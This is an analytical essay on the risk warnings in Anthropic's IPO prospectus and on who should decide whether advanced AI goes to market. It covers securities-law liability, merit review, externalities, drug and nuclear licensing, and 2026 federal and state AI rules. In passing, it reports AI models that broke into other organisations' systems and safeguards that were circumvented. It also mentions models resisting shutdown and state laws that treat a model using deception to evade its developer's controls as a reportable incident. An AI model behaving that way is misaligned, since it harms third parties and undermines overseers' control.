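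The second row shows how much Anthropic could still owe if the prospectus was misleading. At $53 for each of the 1.127 billion shares sold, claims could in theory reach almost $60 billion, though settlements are usually a small fraction of such totals. That possibility gives the company a strong financial reason to get its warnings right, whatever its executives believe about AI.

The buyer at $111.50 recovers no more than the buyer at $83 because the law excludes anything paid above the offer price from damages. Investors who buy on the market must also show that their shares came from this offering, which becomes difficult once other shares are also trading.

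Because the danger may be years away, the deadline for suing may protect the company more than any wording in the prospectus. A buyer must sue within a year of when they discovered the problem, or reasonably should have, and within three years of the offering. No one can bring a section 11 claim over this prospectus after November 2029. Hubinger's estimate covers a decade, so if a catastrophe in 2033 showed that the prospectus had been misleading, people who bought shares in 2026 could no longer sue under section 11.

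### Warnings about the future

Warnings protect a company most when its prospectus makes predictions. Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, courts may not count a hopeful forecast as misleading if specific warnings accompany it, because a reasonable investor would read the two together.

A well-known example is a lawsuit over bonds for the Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City, which Donald Trump was building. The prospectus stated a belief that the casino would earn enough to cover its debts. It also warned that the casino had no operating history, that no one had run one of that size in the city before, and that competition was severe. The bondholders sued when the casino ran into trouble. In 1993 a federal appeals court ruled against them because the warnings addressed the specific things that might make the forecast wrong. The court added that a vague, general disclaimer would ordinarily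 not be enough.

Anthropic makes forecasts that this doctrine could protect. ABC News quotes the company's belief that AI will "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", more than electricity or the internet did. A shareholder who sued over this forecast would have to contend with ninety pages of reasons why Anthropic might not profit from the change. The warning about existential risk would help Anthropic less than the more ordinary warnings about computing costs and competitors, because it is less related to the usual reasons such forecasts fail.

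Congress created a stronger protection in 1995. Under the statutory safe harbour, a company is not liable to private plaintiffs for a forward-looking statement if it identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful cautionary language, or if the plaintiffs cannot prove that it knew the statement was false. But Congress excluded statements made in connection with an initial public offering. New companies have no record of public reporting, and buyers know less about them. Anthropic therefore has to rely on the older, judge-made doctrine for its prospectus, though it can use the safe harbour for its later quarterly and annual reports. Warnings protect the company less in the prospectus than in those reports, which is some reason to doubt that it included them mainly for legal protection.

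Neither protection covers statements about the past or present. A company that says its systems are secure when it knows they are not cannot defend itself by citing a warning that security may fail.

### Events that have already happened

A company can also mislead investors with the warning itself, by describing something that has already happened as a possibility. Two rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, are the leading recent examples.

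In 2018 Google discovered that a software bug had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of users of its social network, Google+. Its parent company, Alphabet, had warned in its annual report that such failures could harm the business. After the discovery, it told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. Shareholders sued, and in 2021 a court allowed their claim to proceed, reasoning that a warning that presents risks as purely hypothetical can mislead if some of them have already come true. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

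The other case concerned Facebook, which warned in its annual report for 2016 that improper access to its users' data could damage its reputation. Shareholders alleged that the company already knew Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had misused such data. Facebook replied that the misuse had not yet damaged its reputation, so the warning was still about the future. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in 2023 and allowed the claims about those statements to continue. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question.

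Both cases arose under the anti-fraud rules, and in both the judges decided only that the shareholders had made a plausible complaint. Courts elsewhere have been more lenient toward companies. The Sixth Circuit reasoned in *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015) that risk factors describe what may happen and are unlikely to mislead investors about what has already happened. But Anthropic is headquartered in San Francisco, where federal courts follow the Ninth Circuit. People who buy its shares would also have an easier case to make than Alphabet's shareholders did, because section 11 does not require them to show an intent to deceive.

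These rulings visibly affected Anthropic's drafting. Its statement, quoted by ABC News, that safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" covers past failures as well as future risk. The company also reported in detail that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. After the rulings, a well-advised company in Anthropic's position would have been candid about these incidents anyway, though Mills may be right to call the filing "an unusually candid warning".

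### The amendment of 2 November

Anthropic changed one of its AI warnings in this way a week after it filed publicly. The warning concerns the speed of Anthropic's own research, which its models increasingly carry out. If AI makes AI research much faster, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them, so it matters whether Anthropic would notice the speedup.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article credited to Zinner and a bot, quotes the successive versions of the disclosure. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify a significant acceleration in our rate of development" until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until afterwards, and it kept that admission in the 10 November version.

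The October sentence was literally true, since a company that has missed something once may miss it again. But a reader would probably have taken it to mean that this had not happened yet. The Ninth Circuit objected to that kind of impression in the Alphabet case. By adding the past event, Anthropic admitted a weakness but also improved its legal position.

The first version could hardly have led to a section 11 claim, because liability under that section depends on what the registration statement contained when it took effect, sixteen days after the amendment. A shareholder who sued over the October wording would also have had to prove a loss, and some investors may see unnoticed acceleration as good news because it means the company's products are improving faster than they thought.

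Anthropic also revised a related passage in the disclosure, about a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its planned safety measures for more capable models. The company meets this threshold when it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the previous pace, and AI's own contribution to research plausibly explains a substantial part of the speed-up. On 2 November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) also reports. On 10 November it said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models, and it removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. If Anthropic had made that determination and still left "may imminently meet" in the final text, shareholders'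 lawyers could have brought a case nearly identical to the Alphabet case.

Outsiders were making the same point during those eight days. On 5 November METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had told the public that the acceleration was less than twofold. METR calculated from the unredacted report that the factor was 1.97, according to Zinner, and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 6 November Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic seemed to her to have already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation. The timing does not show that either publication caused the change of 10 November.

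It is also unclear who prompted the change of 2 November. Rijo notes that a first amendment usually answers SEC comments or updates the accounts, and reads this one as an update because it added third-quarter results. But it also added an admission about missed acceleration, which has nothing to do with quarterly accounts, so someone had gone back over the safety passages as well.

### Opinions and what lies behind them

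The determination of 10 November is partly a forecast, and Anthropic gave investors little information to check it against. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR has said that it could not publish some of Anthropic's forecasts because of the company's redactions. Anthropic says it made the redactions to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

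In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion in a registration statement is not an untrue statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about its basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The investor has to identify those facts and cannot just object that the company gave no reasons. Anthropic's brief account of its determination is therefore lawful unless the company knew something that undercut the determination.

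A buyer might try a similar argument against the sentence on existential risk. The sentence does not mention that Anthropic's chief executive shares the concern, so a reader could suppose that only a few worried employees held this view. The argument would be difficult to win, because Amodei's estimate was widely known and so already part of the total mix. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. If so, it still gave up some legal protection by being vague, because a warning that stated management's own view would have left less for a shareholder to dispute.

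### Regulators and people without shares

Wang's claim that regulators would be unable to blame Anthropic has much less support in law. A prospectus is a communication with investors, and warning them of a risk does not limit the powers of a prosecutor, a state attorney general or a data protection authority. The SEC can still sue if the disclosure turns out to be false.

The warning does not protect Anthropic from claims by people its models might injure, either. Section 11 gives them no claim, so a hospital whose systems a model had damaged would have to sue under other laws, such as those on negligence, defective products or breach of contract. Because the hospital had not bought shares, Anthropic could not argue that it had accepted the risk by investing. Its lawyers could even use the prospectus as evidence that Anthropic had foreseen this kind of harm.

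## Should a securities regulator judge the business itself?

Under merit review, a securities regulator may refuse an offering because it finds the business or the terms unsound or unfair. Officials in many states already had this power when Congress passed the Securities Act in 1933, and an early draft of the federal law included a version of it. Congress chose a disclosure-based regime instead, so the SEC reviews a company's prospectus but leaves investors to judge the business and the terms.

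### The case for disclosure

The best-known argument for disclosure is by Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who later became a Supreme Court justice. In *Other People's Money* (1913), he wrote that "sunlight is said to be the best of disinfectants." He was writing about investment bankers' commissions, which investors ultimately paid without knowing their size. He wanted every prospectus and advertisement to state the commission. If it was excessive, he expected investors to refuse to buy, which would force the bankers to charge less. Something similar had just happened in London, where the public bought only about 10% of nine new issues worth $136 million. The Daily Mail blamed resentment of the underwriters' commissions.

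Brandeis did not want the government to do much more than require disclosure. He wrote that the law "should not seek to prevent investors from making bad bargains". He compared disclosure to the federal food law, which made manufacturers disclose ingredients so that buyers could judge the food for themselves, but did not guarantee its quality or price.

Brandeis also insisted that every notice and advertisement give investors the facts in large type. He thought an earlier British law had failed partly because it only required companies to file their statements with an official. His specimen advertisement, for an imaginary machinery company, sets out the price, the bankers' commission and the names of the firms sharing it in a few short paragraphs. Anthropic's risk factors are public, but at about ninety pages they are far longer than the disclosure Brandeis had in mind.

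Twenty years later, after the stock market crash of 1929, President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress for a federal law based on the same idea. In *Message to Congress on Federal Supervision of Investment Securities*, Roosevelt (1933) called for "full publicity and information" about every new issue sold across state lines. He added "let the seller also beware" to the old rule of "let the buyer beware". But he said the government should do nothing that people might take as "approving or guaranteeing" that a security would keep its value or that a company would make a profit.

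An official who can reject bad investments seems to vouch for the ones they allow. Investors may then check less carefully, and blame the government when they lose money.

The first bill sent to Congress went further than Roosevelt's message. Huston Thompson, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, had modelled it on state laws, according to the SEC Historical Society's *431 Days*. The bill would have let officials revoke a company's registration if its business principles were unsound, as Time's *Caveat Venditor* reported. Congress found it too strict in some places and too lenient in others. Sam Rayburn, a Texas congressman, asked the White House for an alternative, and the request reached Felix Frankfurter, a Harvard law professor and follower of Brandeis. Frankfurter recruited three younger lawyers to write a new draft, which became the basis of the Securities Act.

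James Landis, one of the three, said in a speech that October, *The Securities Act of 1933* (Landis, 1933), that no member of either house had voted against the bill. He also said the Act was less novel than its critics believed, because it drew on almost a century of English company law and on what the states had learned since 1911.

### The case for merit review

In 1911 Kansas passed the first American law regulating the sale of securities, at the urging of its banking commissioner, Joseph Dolley. Dolley called it the "blue sky law" and said the name came from rainmakers who had taken his neighbours' money and fled, leaving the sky as blue as before. All state securities laws are now called blue sky laws.

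The Kansas law required a company to submit its business plan, contracts and finances to Dolley's office before selling shares. He could refuse permission if he found anything unfair or oppressive in its plans or contracts, or if the shares did not "promise a fair return", according to a history by the North Carolina Secretary of State.

Dolley believed farmers and workmen could not protect themselves from professional salesmen, who were "smooth as silk" and could make any scheme look as safe as a government bond. He had run a grocery and then a bank in a town of fewer than 300 people, where neighbours came to him for advice about money. Ress (2023) argues in *Blue Sky, or Buyer Beware* that the law extended this small-town habit to the whole state.

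Ress describes Don Moun Day, a promoter who sold Kansans contracts for five-acre plots in the New Mexico desert. Moun Day promised that irrigation would let them earn $225 an acre from sugar beet. Kansas wheat farmers were then earning about $12 an acre. His buyers paid $200 a plot, or $40 an acre. He had paid $165 for an option to buy the whole 164,000-acre tract at $4 an acre, and the option had expired. Carl Peterson, a state investigator, travelled to New Mexico and found from the records that someone else held the rights to nearly all the water. A federal court later sent Moun Day to prison for mail fraud.

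Peterson began by asking whether the deal was fair to buyers, before anyone in the state government knew it was a fraud. He also checked the facts behind the sales material, which SEC staff do not normally do when they review a prospectus. But merit review works best on promoters who are honest enough to apply for a permit. Moun Day had never applied for one, and he had been selling the contracts in Kansas for about two years before the state stopped him.

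After the federal Act passed, William O. Douglas, a Yale law professor who later chaired the SEC, made a more general case against relying on disclosure. In *Protecting the Investor* (1934), he wrote that balance sheets and contracts would give little help to the people who most needed guidance, because some lacked the training to understand them and others cared only about a quick profit. He accepted that experts would read the filings and that their judgement would affect the market price, which gave everyone else some protection.

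Douglas also noticed that disclosure was harder for established companies than for risky new ones. A large manufacturer had to describe hundreds of complicated activities, while a new gold mine or oil well had little to describe and could register easily. Its promoters could tell the whole truth and still sell people a terrible investment. Douglas wanted the government to have some control over which companies could raise money at all.

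### Objections to Dolley's law

Some Kansas legislators found the law paternalistic. One complained that it would "substitute the brains of the bank department for the brains of the people". The SEC Historical Society's *Wrestling with Reform* recounts that investment bankers argued that people who wanted more than a fair return should share the blame for their losses. Dolley replied that the bankers underestimated the amount of fraud, and that the law had saved the public $6 million in its first year, more than the state's annual budget. That figure was Dolley's own, and he had an incentive to exaggerate it.

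The law also gave one official wide discretion, and an official who decides what is "fair" will attract suspicion of bias even when he is right. When Dolley held up a Wyoming irrigation company's application to sell shares, a clergyman whose brothers were behind the company complained to the governor that Dolley bore a grudge. One of the brothers had been Dolley's pastor and had quarrelled with him over church and school matters. Dolley denied bearing a grudge, and the file supports him. The organisers said they had put in $1.51 million, but only $30,000 of it was cash and much of the rest was IOUs.

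Another case supports Roosevelt's worry about vouching for investments. In 1912 Dolley's office approved the Kansas Casualty and Surety Company, which advertised "Sure Profits for You" and sold shares to about 950 people. The company never came close to paying the dividends it promised and closed within a decade.

The law spread despite these objections. Eleven other states and the Canadian province of Manitoba copied it within two years, and nine more states passed narrower laws against fraudulent offerings. Federal judges struck down several of the early laws, but the Supreme Court upheld revised versions in 1917. Merit review remained common long after the federal Act. Campbell cites a 1997 SEC report that found about 40 states still using it.

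Douglas thought the state laws had failed mainly because each state's power ended at its borders while securities dealers worked across the country. But a federal agency that approved securities would have to understand every kind of business, and he expected the work to be "a thousand fold more complex" than supervising the railways.

### Apple in Massachusetts

In the most famous merit review decision, Massachusetts officials barred the sale of Apple Computer's shares in the state as "too risky", Cole (1980) reported in *An 'Orderly' Debut For Apple* in The New York Times. Apple, then a young maker of personal computers, sold five million shares at $22 each on 12 December 1980. It did not offer the shares at all in 20 states, because some had strict rules and others had poor sales prospects. A Texas official said the state had approved the shares after a long review, but that it had been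 "a close call".

Massachusetts was worried mostly about the price of Apple's shares. At $22 each, the company's 54.2 million shares were worth about $1.19 billion, or about 100 times the $11.7 million it had earned in its latest financial year. Investors could do well only if that profit grew enormously. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in the R Street Institute's *If we had it to do over again, we would have barred*, the state's rules aimed to exclude "highfliers that don't have solid earnings foundations".

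Massachusetts also had in mind the example of Genentech, a biotechnology company that had gone public two months earlier at $35 a share. Its price reached $86 on the first day and closed at $71.25, but had fallen to $39 by the time of Apple's offering, a 45% loss for anyone who had bought at that first close. A Massachusetts official told the Journal that, given another chance, the state would have barred Genentech too.

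Apple later became the most valuable company in the world, and Genentech became one of the most important companies in biotechnology. R Street, a think tank that opposes merit review, treats the two cases as a warning that regulators cannot predict which companies will succeed. The cases do show that merit review can keep ordinary people out of an extremely good investment. The refusal also did not affect the professionals who had already bought shares. The Nautilus Fund of Boston held 360,000 Apple shares at an average cost of $1.63, and each was worth $28.75 by the end of the first day of trading.

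But one spectacular mistake is not enough to condemn the Massachusetts rules. To judge them, one would need to know the returns on all the companies they kept out, not just how many failed. Suppose an investor had put $1,000 into each of ten companies that the state refused. If nine went bankrupt and the tenth rose twentyfold in value, the investor would have turned $10,000 into $20,000, even though the state had been right about nine of the ten.

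Apple's offering gives little support to R Street's further suggestion that regulators like these might have stopped the personal computer industry from getting started. The underwriters had planned to sell 4.5 million shares and sold 5 million, at a price well above their first estimate, without any buyers in Massachusetts. The worry would be more serious if one federal agency made the decision, because a company it refused could not sell its shares in another state instead.

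### Why no state could refuse Anthropic's shares

Massachusetts could not do the same to Anthropic. The *National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996* created a category of "covered securities" that states may not require companies to register. It includes shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange or on Nasdaq's main market. States may not limit or set conditions on the sale of these shares "based on the merits of such offering or issuer". Anthropic's offering fell under this rule because the company listed on the Nasdaq Global Select Market. California, where Anthropic has its headquarters, still reviews the merits of some other offerings (Brockmeyer, 2021), but it could not do so for this one.

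Congress mainly wanted to remove duplication. The House Committee on Commerce reported in *Securities Amendments of 1996* (1996) that having both federal and state regulators made it more expensive for companies to raise money, without a corresponding gain in investor protection. The change was less drastic for large companies because many states had already exempted shares listed on the big exchanges. Apple had no such exemption in 1980 because its shares traded over the counter, through dealers instead of on an exchange.

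The states kept their power to investigate and sue over fraud, but the committee did not expect that power to let them demand an extra warning in a prospectus or object to how the company had written it. If a state alleged in court that a prospectus contained fraudulent financial figures, the court might restrict its use in that state. A state attorney general could therefore sue Anthropic for lying to investors about its safeguards, but could not require a stronger warning about human extinction.

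### What happened after the laws changed

Economists have tried to measure whether the 1933 Act helped investors. George Stigler's *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964) compared new shares sold in the 1920s with new shares sold from 1949 to 1955. He measured each group against the market as a whole for five years. In both periods, buyers fell behind the market by about a fifth in the first year and by roughly another fifth after that. Stigler concluded that federal registration had done little to improve the quality of new shares. Irwin Friend and Edward Herman re-examined his figures the same year and argued that they favoured the later period. The comparison was rough in any case, because a depression and a world war separated the two groups.

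Carol Simon avoided some of this problem by studying new issues from the years just before and after the Act. *The Effect of the 1933 Securities Act on Investor Information and the Performance of New Issues* (Simon, 1989) found no significant change in average returns for companies on the New York Stock Exchange, where investors already had fairly good information. Returns improved markedly for newly public companies on smaller exchanges, where buyers had been paying too much before the Act. Returns also became less spread out on all the exchanges. That may be because investors could price shares more accurately, or because riskier companies had stopped selling shares to the public and raised money privately, as Gregg Jarrell suggested in a study of the same era.

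Simon's finding is the best evidence for Brandeis's view. It suggests that disclosure helps most where investors previously knew least, but it cannot show whether merit review would have helped them more.

The effects of merit review are harder to isolate. States passed their blue sky laws in different years, which let Ashwini Agrawal compare companies before and after the laws in his 2013 study, *The impact of investor protection law on corporate policy and performance*. He found that after a state passed its law, companies there paid higher dividends, issued more shares and grew, and their profits and market values improved. But many of these laws combined merit review with licences for dealers and penalties for fraud, so any of the three could have caused these changes.

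Other scholars have concluded that the laws kept sound securities from willing buyers and made it harder for companies to raise money. Ress tests this by comparing Kansas with New York and Massachusetts, which had rejected such laws. Between 1909 and 1919, manufacturers' capital grew by 129% in Kansas, 116% in New York and 130% in Massachusetts. Output grew by 181% in Kansas, 163% in New York and 169% in Massachusetts. The First World War and many other things also affected growth in those years, so the figures can't show that the law helped, but they do make it harder to believe that it severely damaged the Kansas economy.

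### What "registration" means in Asia

Bai and Shi describe the American system as 注册制, or "registration-based". Chinese readers also know the term from mainland China, which extended a registration system to all its stock exchange boards in February 2023. The two systems are less similar than their shared name suggests.

In mainland China, the stock exchange first reviews an application and questions the company about it. The China Securities Regulatory Commission then decides whether to register the offering. The commission's 2023 rules require the company's business to comply with the state's industrial policy. They also bar a company if it or its controlling shareholders have committed serious violations in the past three years in fields including national security, public safety and public health. China has moved away from a system in which officials approved each offering themselves,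 but regulators can still refuse a company for reasons unrelated to the quality of its prospectus.

Hong Kong's main listing rules explicitly test the business. Rule 8.04 requires both the company and its business to be "suitable for listing" in the stock exchange's opinion. The Securities and Futures Commission, the city's market regulator, can also object to a listing that it thinks would be against the public interest. This power is wider than any in section 8 of the US Securities Act, although Hong Kong's regulators have generally used their discretion to deal with shell companies, doubtful accounts and unsuitable managers.

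In Singapore, where Bai and Shi published their commentary, companies register a prospectus with the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator. The Authority can refuse registration if the prospectus is false or misleading, or if it thinks registration would be against the public interest. The exchange separately decides whether a company is suitable to list. In 2025 a review group set up by the Authority recommended a more disclosure-based approach, with a single body handling both reviews. Singapore was therefore moving closer to the American model, which Bai and Shi questioned at about the same time.

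A regulator in any of these three places would have had more legal room than the SEC to ask whether Anthropic should go public, but not necessarily a standard for deciding. An industrial policy that promotes AI would probably count in an AI company's favour, and a rule about past violations does not cover a disaster that has not happened.

### What a merit regulator would have asked Anthropic

A Massachusetts official applying the rules of 1980 would have had many objections to Anthropic's offering. Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, whereas Apple made a profit. Dolley would have looked at how much of their own money the founders had at risk and how much the underwriters were charging, since he thought sales commissions should not exceed 15%. State regulators have also objected to companies whose insiders keep control through shares with extra votes, as Anthropic's founders do. Any of these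 could have been a reason to refuse the offering, but none concerns the danger of AI to people who don't own the shares.

The Kansas test was about a "fair return". A merit regulator who took existential risk seriously would have treated it as another way for shareholders to lose money, and might have accepted it if the shares were cheap enough. They would also have had no reason to refuse a very profitable company that poisoned a river but sold its shares cheaply, unless fines and lawsuits threatened its profits.

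Douglas wanted a broader review, in which industry bodies supervised by government would approve new securities with the public good in view, as part of New Deal economic planning. He pointed to the Capital Issues Committee of the First World War, which had steered investment towards the war effort. The United States has therefore screened securities for reasons beyond protecting investors, though the committee considered where money was most needed, not whether a product was safe. Douglas's plan depended on the industrial codes of the National Recovery Administration, a system the Supreme Court ended in 1935.

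Even a regulator with Douglas's wider aims would have controlled only Anthropic's access to public investors. Anthropic had built its models with private money, and blocking the offering would not have taken any of them out of use. The company could have kept developing more powerful models for as long as private investors were willing to fund it.

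## Should a safety authority decide instead of investors?

Merit review, like disclosure, exists to protect people who might buy shares. The main argument for having someone other than investors decide is that most of the people advanced AI could harm will never own shares in Anthropic.

### Harm to people outside the sale

An accurate prospectus narrows the gap between what a company knows and what investors know, so investors can offer less for its shares or decline to buy them. People who aren't buying shares can also read the prospectus for free on the SEC's website, but they don't have those options.

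Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality. When an airport and an airline agree on a fee for night flights, they consider fuel, staff and ticket sales, but not the sleep lost by families under the flight path. Describing the noise fully in the airline's prospectus would not help those families. Shareholders might even conclude, correctly, that the airline is more profitable because it doesn't pay for all the harm it causes.

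Existential risk is an externality on a global scale. Someone who paid $83 for an Anthropic share accepted some danger in return for a possible profit, but about eight billion other people face the same danger without being asked and without the possible profit. Chen Bai similarly wrote in The Beijing News the day after the listing that AI's future also concerns workers, ordinary users, public institutions and other countries, and that a few companies' founders, investors and engineers should not decide it alone.

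AI also benefits people who don't buy the shares. If it cures major diseases, as Anthropic hopes, most of the patients will not be shareholders. Investors who weigh only their own gains and losses will therefore leave out most of the good as well as most of the harm. Because the externalities include benefits, the externality argument doesn't prove that companies should stop building advanced AI.

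### When the harm is more than the company can pay

The usual legal remedy for an externality is to make whoever causes the harm pay for it. If Anthropic had to compensate everyone its models injured, its shareholders would ultimately bear the cost, so they would have a financial reason to care about strangers' losses, and the share price would reflect the danger. This is the best argument for leaving the decision to investors, and it holds for some very large disasters. BP survived the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, which cost it about $65 billion. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. Anthropic might therefore have survived a $65 billion bill too, although it had large commitments to its computing suppliers.

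A pandemic started with a biological weapon, one of the misuses listed in Anthropic's risk factors, could cost far more than the company could pay. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion, roughly 120 times what Anthropic held in June. Anthropic could hardly raise the difference by selling new shares, because few people would buy them from a company facing such claims.

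Existing shareholders would not have to make up the difference, because limited liability means they can lose only what they paid for their shares. This lets people invest without risking their homes, but it also lets them ignore any harm beyond what the company can pay for.

Suppose a company with $100 billion in assets could release a model that would be worth $3 billion to its shareholders but has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the release is bad for society as a whole. But the company can lose only its $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. Its shareholders gain $2 billion on average, while the victims bear $9 billion in expected uncompensated losses. Even if the company put all of these figures in its prospectus, investors who read them would still have good reason to buy.

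In a 1984 article, the legal economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits with safety regulation. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for all the harm they might do, which he called the judgment-proof problem, or when victims might never manage to sue. Lawsuits work better when companies understand the danger much better than a regulator would. Frontier AI meets all three conditions. Its worst harms exceed any company's means, and the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, but developers also know more about their models than anyone in government does.

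Insurers can do some of a regulator's work. An insurer with billions at stake inspects a factory, sets conditions and charges careless owners more. But Anthropic warns that "no single insurer" may be able to cover a catastrophe. American property and casualty insurers together held a little over $1 trillion of capital at the end of 2024, and that has to cover every hurricane, fire and car crash they insure. An insurer has no financial reason to check Anthropic's safeguards against harm that its policy doesn't cover, so the warning also matters to people who own no shares.

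If everyone died, there would be no court to award damages. Anthropic's owners and managers would die too, which gives them a stronger reason to be careful than most polluters have. But each of them would also gain far more than an ordinary person if the company succeeded. If they expect a rival to build the same system anyway, they may think holding back would achieve little. Their fear of death also doesn't protect other people from a disaster that the owners and managers would survive.

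### Medicines and nuclear power

The federal food law that Brandeis admired also covered medicines, where it proved too weak. In 1937 a company in Tennessee sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine for infections, without testing whether the solvent was safe. The solvent was poisonous and killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The government could seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" implied that the medicine contained alcohol, which it didn't.

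The following year Congress required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new medicine was safe before they sold it. At first an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected, much as a registration statement can take effect after 20 days. Congress ended that arrangement in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects, mostly in other countries. Since then companies have had to prove that a new medicine is safe and that it works, and the FDA must approve it before they can sell it.

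Nuclear power has needed a licence from the start. A company may not run a commercial reactor in the United States until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finds reasonable assurance that the public will have adequate protection. Congress also had to deal with accidents that could cause more harm than private insurers would cover. In the 1950s, insurers offered only about $60 million per reactor, and companies hesitated to build. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's liability at the private and government cover combined. Reactor operators now pay for the cover themselves, with about $16 billion available from their own insurance and a shared fund. Because a liability cap gives operators less financial reason to be careful, the public depends more on licensing for protection.

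Companies in both industries also disclose their risks to investors. When Moderna went public in December 2018, it warned that no regulator had ever approved a medicine based on its technology. The offering raised about $600 million, two years before the FDA first authorised a Moderna product, its Covid-19 vaccine. Investors could fund the work, but Moderna still needed the FDA's permission to sell the result. Exelon, which owned the largest group of American reactors until 2022, told its shareholders that the liability from a nuclear accident could exceed its resources, including its insurance. Anthropic gives a similar warning about an AI catastrophe, but Exelon's reactors already had licences.

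A safety agency can also improve disclosure to investors. Since 2004, SEC staff have been able to ask the FDA, through a set procedure, to help check what a company says about its dealings with the FDA. No comparable agency had licensed Anthropic's models, so SEC staff who doubted the company's account of its safeguards had no licensing file to consult.

The comparison with the FDA has limits. The FDA judges a particular medicine for a particular use, based on trials that measure how many patients recover or fall ill. An AI model has thousands of uses, and nobody can measure the risk of human extinction with a trial like that. A test just before release would also come too late for some of the dangers Anthropic describes, which would arise earlier, when its models write code and carry out research inside the company.

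### What the federal government did in 2026

As of December 2026, no federal law required a company to get approval before releasing an AI model. The White House had considered the idea. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* recounts that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the FDA approves medicines. Technology companies and other White House officials objected.

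President Trump instead signed an order on 2 June that relies on cooperation. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

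The order adds that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, another legal publication, pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have created one by order without authority from an existing or new law.

The tests measure only cyber abilities. A model would not become a covered model just by being able to help someone make a biological weapon or by resisting being shut down. The order therefore deals with only part of what Anthropic warned investors about, even if every developer cooperates.

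Ten days later the government stopped two models by another means, export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign recipients. On 12 June the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic then shut off every customer to be sure of complying. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later withdrew the controls, and Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 by 1 July, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

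Lutnick based the withdrawal of the export restrictions on a review of "diversion risks", according to his statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion risk is the risk that the models would reach people who should not have them, which is a narrower question than whether a model is safe. Export controls are much better suited to dangers from foreign users than to dangers from the model itself.

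OpenAI soon changed its own plans at the government's request, releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners. The administration cleared a broad launch in July. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that, after what had happened to Anthropic, such a request is voluntary in name only. The Center is a left-leaning think tank, but Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects that officials acted without clear authority from Congress and mostly in secret.

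The administration reportedly finished its framework for voluntary access in August but did not publish it. In October, outsiders still did not know which models it covered, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). "De facto licensing" describes the pressure on companies well, but a real licence has published conditions that a company can prepare to meet, and the company can challenge a refusal in court. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, calls the result "the worst version" of licensing because officials acted arbitrarily and after the fact.

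In September six companies, including Anthropic, signed a safety accord with the White House. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies set deadlines for it on 3 December. Each company agreed to form an internal safety-monitoring team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January. These pledges are voluntary too, and the companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The auditors could still give the public a better check than the prospectus does, if the companies let them publish their findings.

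### California and New York

State law goes further than federal law by placing binding duties on AI developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to follow in January 2027. When both were still bills, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that they shared a core requirement that large developers publish a document explaining how they assess and reduce severe risks and secure their models. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

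California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. That threshold is far below human extinction, so the duty covers many disasters that a company would survive. Both states also count a model using deception to evade its developer's controls as a reportable incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

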